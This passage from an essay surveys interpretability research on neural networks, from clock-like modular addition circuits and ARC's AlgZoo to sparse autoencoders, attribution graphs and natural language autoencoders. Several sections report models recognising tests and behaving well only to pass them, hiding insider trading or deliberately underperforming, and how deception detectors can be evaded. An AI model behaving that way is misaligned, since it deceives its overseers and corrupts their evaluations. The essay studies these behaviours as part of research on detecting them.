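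Nanda and colleagues trained the network, which had more than 200,000 weights, on 30 percent of the possible pairs. At first it only memorised those pairs. Much later in training, it rather suddenly began to get the other pairs right. The researchers found that it had learned to place each number at an angle around a circle and add the angles with trigonometry.

The same method works on an ordinary clock, where each hour is 30 degrees. Nine o'clock is at 270 degrees, with a cosine of 0 and a sine of −1. Five o'clock is at 150 degrees, with a cosine of about −0.87 and a sine of 0.5. Two formulas from school trigonometry give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

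cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

The angle with this cosine and sine is 60 degrees, which is two o'clock. The network scores each candidate answer by the cosine of the difference between its angle and the combined angle. Two o'clock scores 1, one and three o'clock each score 0.87, and eight o'clock, directly opposite, scores −1.

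The right answer's score of 1 is only slightly higher than three o'clock's 0.87, and with 113 numbers around the circle the gap would be less than 0.002. The network therefore used several circles at once, and the numbers advance by a different amount on each. Nanda and colleagues found that it relied on five. If a second clock moves 150 degrees for each hour, three o'clock scores −0.87 on it, so its total across both clocks is 0. The right answer scores 2, and no other hour scores more than 1.

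The evidence for this explanation is good. A sum of the five cosines accounted for about 95 percent of the variation in the network's scores. Keeping only the parts of the final scores that belonged to these circles improved the network's performance, and removing the circles made it fail. The explanation is also a communicable theory in every sense, since anyone who remembers some trigonometry can check it with a pencil and use it to write a similar network by hand.

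Later that year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed that similar networks can solve the same problem differently. One alternative takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. Halfway between nine and five o'clock is seven o'clock, and twice seven is 14, or two o'clock. Unlike the other procedure, this one works poorly on a circle where the numbers are almost opposite each other, because the halfway point is near the centre and gives almost no direction. The network then has to rely on its other circles. Zhong and colleagues could tell from this difference which procedure a network was using. They found that small changes in a network's design or starting weights could switch it from one to the other, and that some networks used several procedures at the same time.

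So an explanation of one network may not hold for another that does the same task. Researchers also disagreed about how networks combine two ways of shuffling five objects, a task with a similar mathematical structure. In 2023 Bilal Chughtai and colleagues explained these networks with a method related to the clock method. Dashiell Stander and colleagues then reported a different mechanism for the same task. Both groups supported their explanations with interventions, so researchers needed a stricter way to compare them.

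### Turning an explanation into a proof

*A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) builds directly on the microprocessor study. It proposes defining reverse engineering as summarising a computation faithfully and concisely. Like the mechanists' account, this definition requires more than a match between inputs and outputs.

In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues found a way to measure both qualities together. They asked how briefly people could prove that a network gets at least a certain share of its answers right. Someone who knows nothing about the network can prove this by running it on every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy but makes the proof extremely long. Someone who understands the network can use its structure to write a much shorter proof, which will still guarantee a high accuracy if that understanding is right.

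Suppose a network reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. There are 16,777,216 possible inputs. A researcher believes the network pays most attention to the largest number and copies it. For each possible largest number, she can look for the other three numbers that would bring the network closest to a wrong answer, and check only that case. If the network answers correctly there, it must be right on every input with that largest number, so she needs 64 checks instead of nearly 17 million.

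However, the short proof may guarantee a much lower accuracy than the network achieves. If the network fails the worst case for 50, the researcher can guarantee nothing about the 515,201 inputs whose largest number is 50, even if the network gets almost all of them right. The accuracy she can guarantee falls by about 3 percentage points. She could recover most of the loss by checking more cases, but the proof would be longer.

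Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 small transformers trained to find the largest number. They found that shorter proofs needed more understanding of the network, and that a more faithful understanding led to a better guarantee. Their main difficulty was that a simple account of a network's weights always differs from the actual weights by small amounts that follow no pattern. If 100 such differences can each push a score up or down by 0.01, they will mostly cancel and change the total by about 0.1. But a proof must allow for all of them pushing the same way, which would change it by 1. In a network with several layers, this allowance grows at each step until the guarantee is worthless.

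Wilson Wu and colleagues used the same method later in 2024 to examine the two rival explanations of shuffling. They could not get a useful guarantee from either, so both had evidently left out something important. They then worked out a fuller explanation and turned it into a proof that takes about a third as long as checking every pair of shuffles. The proof guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks they had trained, but the new explanation still falls short for the rest.

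### AlgZoo

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, has tried an approach that does not require a proof. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, each trained on a simple task. ARC's researchers say the largest one they "more-or-less fully understand" has 32 weights. The next one they studied closely has 432, and they have not fully explained it.

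ARC asks researchers to estimate a network's accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without running it on examples. Researchers usually estimate accuracy by sampling. If a network is right about 95 percent of the time, a test on 10,000 random inputs will typically come within about 0.2 percentage points of the true figure. ARC counts an estimate from the weights as good if it comes at least as close with the same amount of computation. Unlike a proof, such an estimate may assume that small leftover terms mostly cancel.

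This test matters because sampling, though easy, is of little use for very rare failures. If a network does something disastrous on one input in a billion, a tester who tries a million inputs will almost certainly miss it, whereas someone who can calculate the behaviour from the weights might find it. ARC says estimating such small probabilities is one of the main uses it has in mind.

ARC has a stricter standard for full understanding, which it calls surprise accounting and measures in bits. Checking something about the weights that would come out right by luck half the time adds one bit of surprise, and checking something that would come out right only one time in 2,048 adds 11. The total also includes any surprise that remains about the accuracy after the explanation. Training selects an unusual set of weights from all the possible ones, and the rarer that set is, the more bits of selection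 it took. ARC calls an explanation full if the total surprise is no more than that number of bits.

The networks ARC has studied most are meant to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They read one number at a time and keep a few running values, one per neuron. The simplest reads only two numbers, so it only has to identify which is smaller. It has two neurons and ten weights.

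ARC's researchers wrote a tidy version of this network by hand, which a reader can work through on paper. When the first number arrives, neuron A stores it if it is positive, and neuron B stores its size if it is negative. When the second number arrives, A becomes the second number minus the first, and B becomes the first minus the second, with negative results set to zero as usual. The network then scores the first position as A − B and the second as B − A, and picks the position with the higher score.

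For the list 3, 5, neuron A holds 3 and neuron B holds 0 after the first number. After the second, A holds 5 − 3 = 2, and B holds 0 because 3 − 5 is negative. The first position scores 2 and the second −2, so the network correctly picks the first number as the smaller. For the list −4, 1, A holds 0 and B holds 4 after the first number. After the second, A holds 1 − (−4) = 5 and B holds 0, so the first position again scores higher.

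The trained network has the same pattern of positive and negative weights, but the sizes of the weights are slightly off. ARC's researchers showed that the possible pairs of numbers fall into six regions, and that in each region the network decides by comparing a fixed multiple of the first number with a fixed multiple of the second. The multiples differ in four regions, but in a direction that cannot cause a mistake. They should be equal in the other two, and they match to about one part in 2,048. The network can therefore go wrong only when the two numbers are almost the same. The researchers calculated that it makes about one mistake in 13,000, very close to the rate they measured. Estimating the rate by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of examples.

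The surprise came to about 40 bits. Checking the signs of the ten weights and the sizes of four of them accounted for 14 bits, comparing the multiples in the four safe regions for 4, and the two near-matches for 11 each. ARC considers 40 bits a plausible figure for how much selection training had to do, so it counts this network as fully understood.

The researchers could not analyze larger networks this way, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. For the network with 32 weights, which reads three numbers, they saved work by finding regions that were nearly mirror images. Their estimate roughly matched the result from sampling. They also wrote an improved version of the network by hand, which is right 99.99 percent of the time, compared with 98.5 percent for the trained one.

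The network with 432 weights takes ten numbers, has 16 neurons and is right 95.3 percent of the time. The researchers worked out what five of the neurons do. One holds the largest number up to the previous step, or zero if none has been positive. Another holds the amount by which the newest number exceeds that value, or zero if it doesn't. After the network receives 3 and then 8, these two neurons hold 3 and 5. If the next number is 5, the first neuron becomes 3 + 5 = 8, and the second becomes 0 because 5 is less than 8. The other three neurons compare the newest number with the largest so far, and two of them leave out one particular earlier number. This is useful because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest.

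The remaining 11 neurons have denser connections, and the researchers could not assign them clear roles. They also had no good way to handle the errors in their approximations. They say it would be a major breakthrough to estimate this network's accuracy as well as sampling does, and they have challenged other researchers to try.

Two readers who took up the challenge made some progress, but neither produced the full explanation that ARC wants. One closely approximated the values of four neurons using the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest had arrived. The other found that the network became perfectly accurate when every number except the largest two was set to zero, which suggests that interference from the smaller numbers causes its mistakes. This reader also found that removing almost any neuron did serious damage, and that the network's running values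 follow a spiral that keeps track of positions. When asked to use this account to estimate the network's accuracy, the reader produced a more detailed analysis but doubted that it met ARC's requirements.

Other small networks are available for anyone to try to explain. Bau Lab publishes a new one most months in its *Mech Interp Puzzles*, such as a network that counts how many different symbols appear in a list of ten.

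### If hundreds of weights are too many

Someone who read one weight per second could read all 432 in about seven minutes. The weights are a short, exact description of the network, but people still cannot use them to explain its accuracy. Finding circuits is hard in general, but that is not much of an obstacle here, because 16 neurons have only 65,536 combinations and a computer can test them all. The network is fairly strong evidence that a person can have a complete, short description of a system and still not understand it. It doesn't show that the network will remain unexplained, since few people have worked on it.

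ARC argues that fully understanding such networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding language models, which can easily do the same tasks. That seems right if "fully" means the same in both cases. Anyone who hopes to explain every part of a model with billions of weights should be worried that researchers are stuck on one with 432. But most people who study language models want to know less, such as whether a model relied on a particular fact, and a failure to calculate a small network's accuracy is weak evidence about whether they can find that out.

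The number of weights is also a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain. The network Nanda and colleagues studied had hundreds of times more weights than the one ARC failed to explain, but modular addition works the same way for every number, so a single formula covers all of them. Nanda and colleagues also had an easier standard to meet, because they did not have to account for the last 5 percent of the variation.

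ARC may even have met Lillicrap and Kording's standard of being able to write an equally good network without training it. Its researchers used what they had learned from the five neurons to write a network by hand that is right 99 percent of the time, more often than the trained one. People can evidently understand how to solve a problem without understanding how a particular network solves it. That is enough for a programmer who needs the second-largest number, but not for someone who has to predict when the trained network will fail.

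The handwritten network uses 22 neurons, while the trained one has 16. The trained network's connections may be tangled because it had to fit too many comparisons into too few neurons. If so, a larger network trained on the same task might be easier to explain. Researchers could test this by adding neurons and checking whether more of them have clear roles. Some researchers have tried a related idea on language models, training them with most weights held at zero so that each neuron has only a few connections to explain.

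## Explaining language models from their parts

A researcher can try to account for every weight in a network as small as those in AlgZoo. A language model has too many weights for that, so she picks one behaviour, such as naming a state capital. She breaks the model's activations into features and traces which features affect which others. Then she changes some of those features to see whether the model's answer changes as her explanation predicts.

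### Finding the features

Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, as *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) notes, which makes it awkward to explain a model neuron by neuron. One likely reason is that models have more features to store than neurons, so each feature gets its own mixture of neurons. Suppose two neurons store three features. Each unit of feature A adds 1 to the first neuron's activation, each unit of B adds 1 to the second's, and each unit of C adds 0.6 to the first and 0.8 to the second. If the activations are 3 and 4, the model could be representing A at strength 3 and B at strength 4, or C alone at strength 5.

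A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to choose between such descriptions. It has a long list of possible features and rebuilds the model's activations from a few of them at a time. In a common version, training makes this total as small as possible:

error² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

The error is the distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones, and λ is a number the researchers choose. Both descriptions above rebuild the activations perfectly, but the strengths add up to 7 for A and B together and 5 for C, so training favours C. This assumes that the model uses few features at once, which may not always be true.

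In May 2024 Anthropic published results from applying this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, with up to 34 million features. One feature was active when the model processed text about the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers raised that feature's activity far above its normal level, the model began describing itself as the bridge.

Autoencoders for real models never rebuild the activations perfectly, and the errors can make a model much worse at predicting text. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described an autoencoder with 16 million features for GPT-4. When they replaced GPT-4's activations with the rebuilt ones, it predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

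### How Claude gets from Dallas to Austin

A list of features does not show how a model uses them. In March 2025 Anthropic published a way to trace this with diagrams called attribution graphs, each covering a single prompt. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised a link between the two cities, or it could identify the state first and then the state's capital.

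To find out, the researchers trained a replacement for the model's neurons, made of 30 million features, few of which are active at once. They copied the original model's attention pattern, which determines how much the model draws on each earlier word, and held it fixed. Wherever the replacement's numbers still differed from the original's, they added an error term to make up the difference. The corrected replacement gives exactly the same answer as the original, and the input to each feature is a sum to which each earlier feature contributes its strength multiplied by the weight of the connection.

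The following invented numbers illustrate such a sum for a feature that promotes the word "Austin". A Texas feature with strength 4 and a connection of 0.5 contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2. A feature that prompts the model to name a capital contributes 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, and a Dallas feature contributes 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. If the error terms contribute another 0.4, the total is 4. The Texas feature then supplies half of the total, and the error terms, whose content nobody has identified, supply a tenth.

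In the real graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and the word "capital" activated features that prompt the model to name a capital. Together these promoted "Austin". A weaker path ran directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model also used a memorised link. To check this account, the researchers switched off the Texas features in the original model and switched on California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". Geiger and colleagues used the same kind of swap to test whether a network holds the sum of two digits.

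This explanation is a theory that people can communicate to one another, but it covers only one answer. Anthropic's researchers reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. A person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words.

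The error terms also contain much that the method leaves unexplained. In a smaller model that the researchers used to develop the method, the replacement without error terms chose the same next word as the original only about half the time. The researchers also had to trim the graphs to make them readable, which typically removed nine-tenths of the items and about a fifth of the explained behaviour. And because they copied the attention pattern, the graphs cannot show why the model drew on the word "Dallas".

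People also had to decide which features belonged together and what to call each group. In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) warn that readers can mistake labels supplied by the explainer for the model's own concepts. The swap to Sacramento is good evidence that the Texas label fits in this prompt, but weaker evidence that the same features mean Texas wherever they are active.

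Pafla and colleagues think users instead need to learn from an explanation what would change the answer. They imagine a clinic that gives patients with chest pain one point for an abnormal heart trace, one for a high level of troponin (a protein that damaged heart muscle releases), and half a point for being over 65. It subtracts a point if the pain clearly has another cause. Patients with at least 2 points see a cardiologist the same day. A 70-year-old with an abnormal trace has 1.5 points, and a high troponin result raises this to 2.5, so the nurse can say that the troponin result changed the decision. A chatbot in the same clinic replies that it depends on the overall picture. An attribution graph would help the nurse less than the scoring rule, because someone has to draw and read a new graph each time she changes a fact in the prompt.

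### Twenty-six attention heads

In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues made the best-known early attempt to explain a language model's behaviour from its parts. They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Juana, Kristi and the mango, where it has to name the person who receives the gift. The model has 144 attention heads, which copy information from earlier words to later ones, and they found a circuit of 26 for this task. Some of these heads detect that one name has occurred twice, others steer the model away from that name, and a final group copies the other name. On its own, the circuit reproduced about 87 percent of the model's preference for the right name.

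When the researchers switched off the main heads that copy the name, backup heads took over, and the preference fell by only about 5 percent. Interpretability researchers call this self-repair, and McKiernan had warned about the same problem in brain simulations. A few other heads lowered the preference for the right answer, for reasons that were unclear at the time.

The circuit is also large. Leo Gao points out in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that each head has 64 channels, more than 1,600 in all, and that the circuit leaves the model's ordinary neurons unexplained. The researchers silenced the other heads by substituting averages from similar sentences, and the 87 percent depends on that choice. In 2024 Joseph Miller and colleagues showed that such choices can greatly change the scores of circuits like this one.

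### Why Google DeepMind cut back on sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and announced in March 2025 that it would give them less priority. Neel Nanda and his team explained why in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that December. They had mostly measured progress by how small they could make the reconstruction error with a given number of active features. They reduced the error but could not say what that allowed anyone to do.

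The team learned more from practical tests. For example, a developer may want to detect users with harmful intent, including those who word their requests in unfamiliar ways. The team had expected detectors that relied on a few clear features from an autoencoder to cope better with unfamiliar inputs, but they mostly did not. On harmful intent, the autoencoders did worse than a simpler method. They also did poorly when the team tried to make models forget chosen knowledge.

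Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, thought the team had drawn the wrong conclusion. Marks argued that the experiment tested whether detectors generalise better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts. If they don't, the result shows a limit of interpretability in general more than a fault in autoencoders, and building a better autoencoder would not help.

The DeepMind team still recommends autoencoders for finding things nobody thought to look for. Researchers have used them to discover that a model represents whether it knows facts about a person, and to uncover a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model. But when researchers already know what they want to study, the team advises them to collect examples of it instead.

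The team saw no sign that the errors would go away. A larger autoencoder picks out new concepts from what was error in a smaller one, so the error is not just noise. If Cammarata is right that people can already understand most individual neurons, autoencoders are less necessary.

Some researchers have tried using a second network to describe activations in ordinary sentences. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given sentence, and that the thoughts described may be made up.

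### Models trained to be easier to explain

If the parts of ordinary models are too tangled to explain, developers could train models with fewer connections. In November 2025 Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this with small language models, keeping nearly all the weights at zero throughout training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

In one of their tasks, the model had to close a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In the circuit they found, one neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention channel later in the model uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string. The model then produces the matching mark.

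Gao says that about half a dozen attention channels and neurons can explain behaviours roughly as complex as the one Wang and colleagues studied, and that a person can often fully understand such a circuit in a day. Part of the improvement comes from studying different models and tasks. But the researchers also trained models with ordinary weights that predicted text as well as the sparse models, and found that the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller.

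Gao and colleagues also used a somewhat stricter test of faithfulness. They replaced everything outside the circuit with its average over all the training text, where Wang and colleagues had used averages over similar sentences. Averages over similar sentences can still contain information about the kind of sentence being processed, and averages over all text contain much less of it. Gao and colleagues accept that their test is weaker than the best one available, causal scrubbing, in which researchers replace activations with ones from other inputs that their explanation treats as equivalent.

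The researchers estimated that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models with the same abilities, so nobody could afford to build a leading model this way. Most of each sparse model also remains unexplained, and Gao says that neurons picked at random from it are much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits.

One of the circuits shows that a short explanation can reveal a rare failure. To close a nested list in Python, the model has to track how many brackets are open. The researchers found that it estimates this by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the text so far. Two open brackets in 10 pieces of text give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1, so a cutoff of 0.15 would separate them. But in a list of 40 pieces, two brackets give only 0.05, so the model should count them as one. My figures simplify the calculation, but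 the researchers did predict from the circuit that the model would make errors on long lists, and it did.

### A terabyte and a paragraph

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott would not expect many successes of this kind in large models. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they note that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while people can work with perhaps a paragraph at a time, which is less than a kilobyte. An explanation that short would be about a billion times smaller than the model. They add that if one existed, the model itself could probably be far simpler.

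They also argue that a shorter explanation leaves out important details. Much of a model's complexity handles cases that no simple rule covers, and they think risks often arise in these cases. They quote the psychologist Bob Rehder, who found that explaining things leads learners to look for general patterns and may cause them to overlook exceptions.

This is a good argument against explaining a whole model in a paragraph. Suzuki and Wang's inequality supports it, since a system that stores a million random telephone numbers has no short faithful explanation. But most questions do not concern the whole model. The account of how Claude finds the capital of the state containing Dallas leaves out everything the model has learned about balloons, and this doesn't make it a worse explanation. The account also doesn't suggest that anyone could build a smaller Claude, because it describes how the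 model combines two facts and doesn't contain the other 49 state capitals.

Hendrycks and Hiscott are much more convincing on questions about everything a model might do. Suppose a company wants to know whether its model will ever help someone build a weapon. The company may have an excellent explanation of how the model refuses ordinary requests, but the exception could lie in what the explanation leaves out. Studying the Python circuit revealed a weakness in that circuit, which is encouraging, but it could not have revealed one elsewhere in the model.

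Hendrycks and Hiscott describe an explanation that failed just outside the conditions in which researchers had tested it. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months studying how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, answers multiple-choice questions, and found a group of parts that seemed responsible. Those parts performed worse when the team slightly changed the format of the questions, so other parts must have been involved. Earlier researchers had found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT, but the pattern vanished when they used a different collection of sentences.

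Hendrycks and Hiscott are too harsh when they conclude from cases like these that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent". Saliency maps, one of their examples, only highlight the parts of an image that seem to matter most, and were never an attempt to find a mechanism. Their list also omits attribution graphs, which Anthropic had published two months earlier.

They would rather start with representation engineering, which reads and alters patterns of activity across many neurons. But a single pattern for honesty is an even shorter description than a circuit, so it leaves out more. Researchers find such a pattern from examples, and it may not hold in a rare case unlike any of them. The argument about lost exceptions therefore applies at least as strongly to representation engineering. Developers can test a pattern on difficult cases without understanding how it arises,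 but researchers can test circuits on such cases too.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also compare AI to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking every molecule. But modern forecasts are still long descriptions, in which computers divide the atmosphere into millions of boxes and calculate the wind, temperature and moisture in each. Meteorologists can ignore individual molecules because physicists know laws that hold for whole boxes of air. Nobody has found comparable laws for the patterns in a language model.

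They also argue that models often keep most of their behaviour after losing entire layers, which suggests to them that individual parts matter less than the organisation between them. But the backup heads in GPT-2 suggest that a part may matter a great deal in the intact model even if others can replace it.

### How much understanding to aim for

By the end of 2025, interpretability researchers disagreed about whether to aim for a full explanation of language models. That April, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had written that recent breakthroughs had convinced him the field was on the right track. But Nanda, who had helped found the field, came to consider its most ambitious goal probably dead, according to Wiblin's introduction to an interview with him.

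*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why his team gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Besides self-repair and the errors in autoencoders, the team cites how people now use models. A model may write a long chain of reasoning, use software tools and read the results, and an explanation of one predicted word covers very little of this. Models built to be easier to explain showed no sign of becoming cheap enough for a leading developer to use.

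The team now prefers problems where researchers can tell whether they have succeeded, and its main example is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of bad behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0 percent, because the model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used one pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the activations associated with recognising a test. When they subtracted this direction, the rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8 percent.

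Lindsey's team understood very little about how the model recognised a test, but could subtract the direction without knowing more. Despite years of work, methods based on sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple subtraction. However, the direction might also have contained something related to bad behaviour, so subtracting it could have caused some of the 8 percent. Nanda's team doubts this happened but says researchers need to check for it.

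Gao thinks that partial methods will eventually fail without warning. Someone who fixes a program by switching settings until it works cannot tell when it will break again. Gao compares outside tests of a model to print statements in a program, which each give a programmer a little information, sometimes misleading. A debugger shows her what the program is doing, and she often discovers several wrong assumptions at once. He expects seeing inside a model to matter most when its behaviour fits more than one explanation, such as when it might be pretending to share its developers' aims. Knowledge of why a method works is also more likely to carry over to future models that differ from today's.

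A commenter on Gao's post adds that developers who rely on a partial signal may make it unreliable. If they choose or train models by whether a deception detector flags them, they favour models whose deception it misses. A fuller understanding would let them correct the cause of the deception instead, and might be harder for a model to evade.

Another reader doubts that full understanding is possible, if it means that one person can answer any question about a model. This reader writes that a model contains much of the detail of the world, and "a human can't contain all of it". Gao's supporters might answer that the person can look up the relevant detail for each question, given enough time. The reader replies that the person would still have to show that nothing hidden elsewhere in the model makes the answer wrong, and would need all the detail again to do that perfectly.

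The reply seems right about questions that cover every possible input, but too strong for questions about a single answer. When a model answers "Austin", a computer can record every activation that went into the answer. A researcher can then replace everything outside her proposed circuit and check whether the model still answers "Austin". Features that were inactive on this prompt did not contribute to the answer, so she can ignore what they do on other prompts. She does have to consider those features if she wants to predict the model's response to a different prompt. A computer can search the rest of the model for her, but she needs some idea of what it should look for.

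Researchers could also give up certainty and aim for answers much more reliable than those from practical methods. ARC does this when it assumes in its estimates that small leftover terms mostly cancel. The same reader was once more hopeful about this approach, but now thinks that self-repair and attention heads that make the right answer less likely make it hard in practice. The reader adds that there is little reason to call a project with this weaker goal ambitious, but still wants the work to continue and suspects that the two sides may not disagree much about what researchers should do.

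A mathematician commenting on the same post suggested that researchers might be able to explain a model on each small region of its inputs and still have no explanation that covers them all. The study of how GPT-2 small adds three numbers gives some evidence for this, since the model used different algorithms for different inputs. People could then look up the right explanation for an input, as a doctor looks up a disease, but they would need a reliable way to tell which region the input belongs to.

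The two sides disagree most clearly about how to measure progress. Nanda's team at DeepMind wants to judge ambitious work, like any other, by whether it helps with a practical task. "The pragmatic interpretability trap" objects that researchers will then keep whatever beats a simple method on that task, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. Nobody could have listed the uses of Newton's mechanics before he worked it out. Nanda's team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do and that it is easy to spend months on an explanation that turns out to be wrong.

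Gao would measure understanding more directly. For example, researchers could write down when they think each feature is active, replace the real activations with the ones their descriptions predict, and see how much worse the model becomes. He admits that on the strongest such measures, all existing methods get "a score of precisely zero", so researchers have to use weaker ones for now. He hopes they can improve on these until they have a model that people can understand and that is about as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. The patterns they found there would make the next model easier to explain. If GPT-2 needed just as much work from the beginning, that would be strong evidence against his plan.

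## Explaining language models by high-level descriptions and by their training

Gao hopes to explain a language model by working up from its parts. But people ask many questions about models without referring to parts, such as whether one is lying or why it suddenly answered in Russian. Researchers have tried to answer these questions with higher-level descriptions that deliberately leave out most of the mechanism.

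### Directions that track a trait

In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues introduced representation engineering, in which researchers look for a direction in a model's activations that tracks a trait, then use it to change the model's behaviour. To find a direction for honesty, they gave a model statements with instructions to be honest or dishonest, and compared the activations. The simplest version subtracts the average activations under the dishonest instructions from the average under the honest ones. If two neurons average 3 and 1 under the honest instructions and 1 and 2 under the dishonest ones, the direction is (2, −1). If the neurons later have activations of 4 and 1, the honesty score is 2 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 7, and if they have activations of 1 and 3, the score is −1. To make the model more honest, a researcher adds a multiple of the direction to its activations as it writes.

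A direction is useful only if it also works on cases unlike the examples it came from. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained similar detectors on simple examples of honesty and dishonesty, then tested them on responses in which Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, hid insider trading or deliberately did badly on a test. With the threshold set to flag 1 percent of ordinary chat responses, a detector caught 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive ones. The researchers still didn't consider this good enough for a robust defence, and a rough calculation supports their view. If one response in 10,000 were deceptive, then out of a million responses the detector would correctly flag about 97 and wrongly flag about 10,000. Someone would have to check about 100 flagged responses to find each deceptive one.

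Later that year Runjin Chen and colleagues automated the search for directions. A language model turns a short description of a trait, such as sycophancy, into contrasting instructions, and a program computes the direction from them. In two small models, the score just before an answer correlated with how strongly the answer showed the trait, at 0.75 to 0.83. But much of that correlation came from comparing instructions that openly encouraged the trait with ones that discouraged it, and the scores were less reliable for subtler differences.

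In 2025 Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published AxBench, which compares methods for detecting concepts in two of Google's Gemma models and for steering the models towards them. Subtracting averages was among the best ways to detect a concept, but asking for the concept in the prompt steered the models better than any method that altered their activations, including those that used directions.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used contrasting prompts to find a direction for recognising that it is being tested in Claude Opus 4.6, as Lindsey's team had done with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then steered the model along it. On all six tests they tried, adding the direction increased the signs that the model recognised the test, and subtracting it reduced them. On some of these tests the model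 never mentioned any suspicion, so the researchers had to look for the signs in its activations.

A direction leaves out almost everything about the model's state except the one property it is meant to track. An honesty direction for Llama 3.3 is a list of 8,192 numbers, but people see only its label and a score. The score doesn't show what the model is lying about, and the label may be wrong. If all the dishonest examples were play-acting, the direction might track play-acting rather than dishonesty in general, and a researcher would discover this only by testing it on other kinds of lie.

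### Descriptions in words

People have to choose a trait before they can look for its direction. Anthropic's researchers wanted a method that could also reveal things nobody had thought to ask about, and in May 2026 they published one, called a natural language autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds activations from features that people still have to label, whereas this method rebuilds them from ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train it as follows:

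1. They run a text through the model they want to study and record its activation at one position, in a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
2. A copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives the activation in place of a word in a fixed prompt, and writes four or five short passages about it.
3. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads only those passages and produces a list of numbers.
4. A program measures how far these numbers are from the real activation. The verbalizer gets a higher reward for a smaller error, and the reconstructor adjusts its weights to reduce the error.

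An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because the original model never learned to read an activation as a word. So the researchers first train both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the texts that produced the activations. They later penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far from the style it learned in this stage. Nothing else in the training requires the descriptions to be readable or true.

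They score the method by the share of variation it recovers:

share recovered = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean activation)

If always guessing the mean gives an error of 10 and the rebuilt activations give an error of 3, they remove 7 of the 10, so the share is 0.7. Training on the summaries typically brought the share to between 0.3 and 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

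Most of the 60 to 80 percent score seems to reflect the words the model has just processed, which anyone could get from the transcript. The score therefore doesn't show that 60 to 80 percent of the model's state fits into words. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained several versions on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Each of its activations has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total. The longest description they allowed was 150 pieces of text, which can contain at most about 2,600 bits. One version still recovered about 0.8 of the variation, so the activations must follow strong patterns. But a reconstructor given only the last 12 pieces of the original text, and no description, recovered 0.64.

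The score also measures the size of an error, not its consequences. If a hidden trigger changes an activation only slightly but completely changes the model's behaviour, a description that omits the trigger will score almost as well as one that includes it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention a related worry, that a model may be unable to put such a trigger into words, although other methods can detect it. Each description also covers a single layer at a single position, so it cannot show how the model arrived at that activation or what it will do next.

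### Invented details and hidden meanings

The descriptions often contain false statements. When Claude read a rhyme about a rabbit, the verbalizer's description included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Its description for a passage on Korean history included a source that was not in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were right more often than specific details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in descriptions of neighbouring positions. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training.

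When Bazzani and Mossing rewarded true claims and penalised false ones throughout training, the verbalizer avoided errors by becoming vague. One text about a Korean language event referred to Cornell gift cards. The ordinary verbalizer wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola, while the penalised one mentioned only a "likely university setting". A short period of penalties at the end of training made the descriptions more accurate without making them much vaguer.

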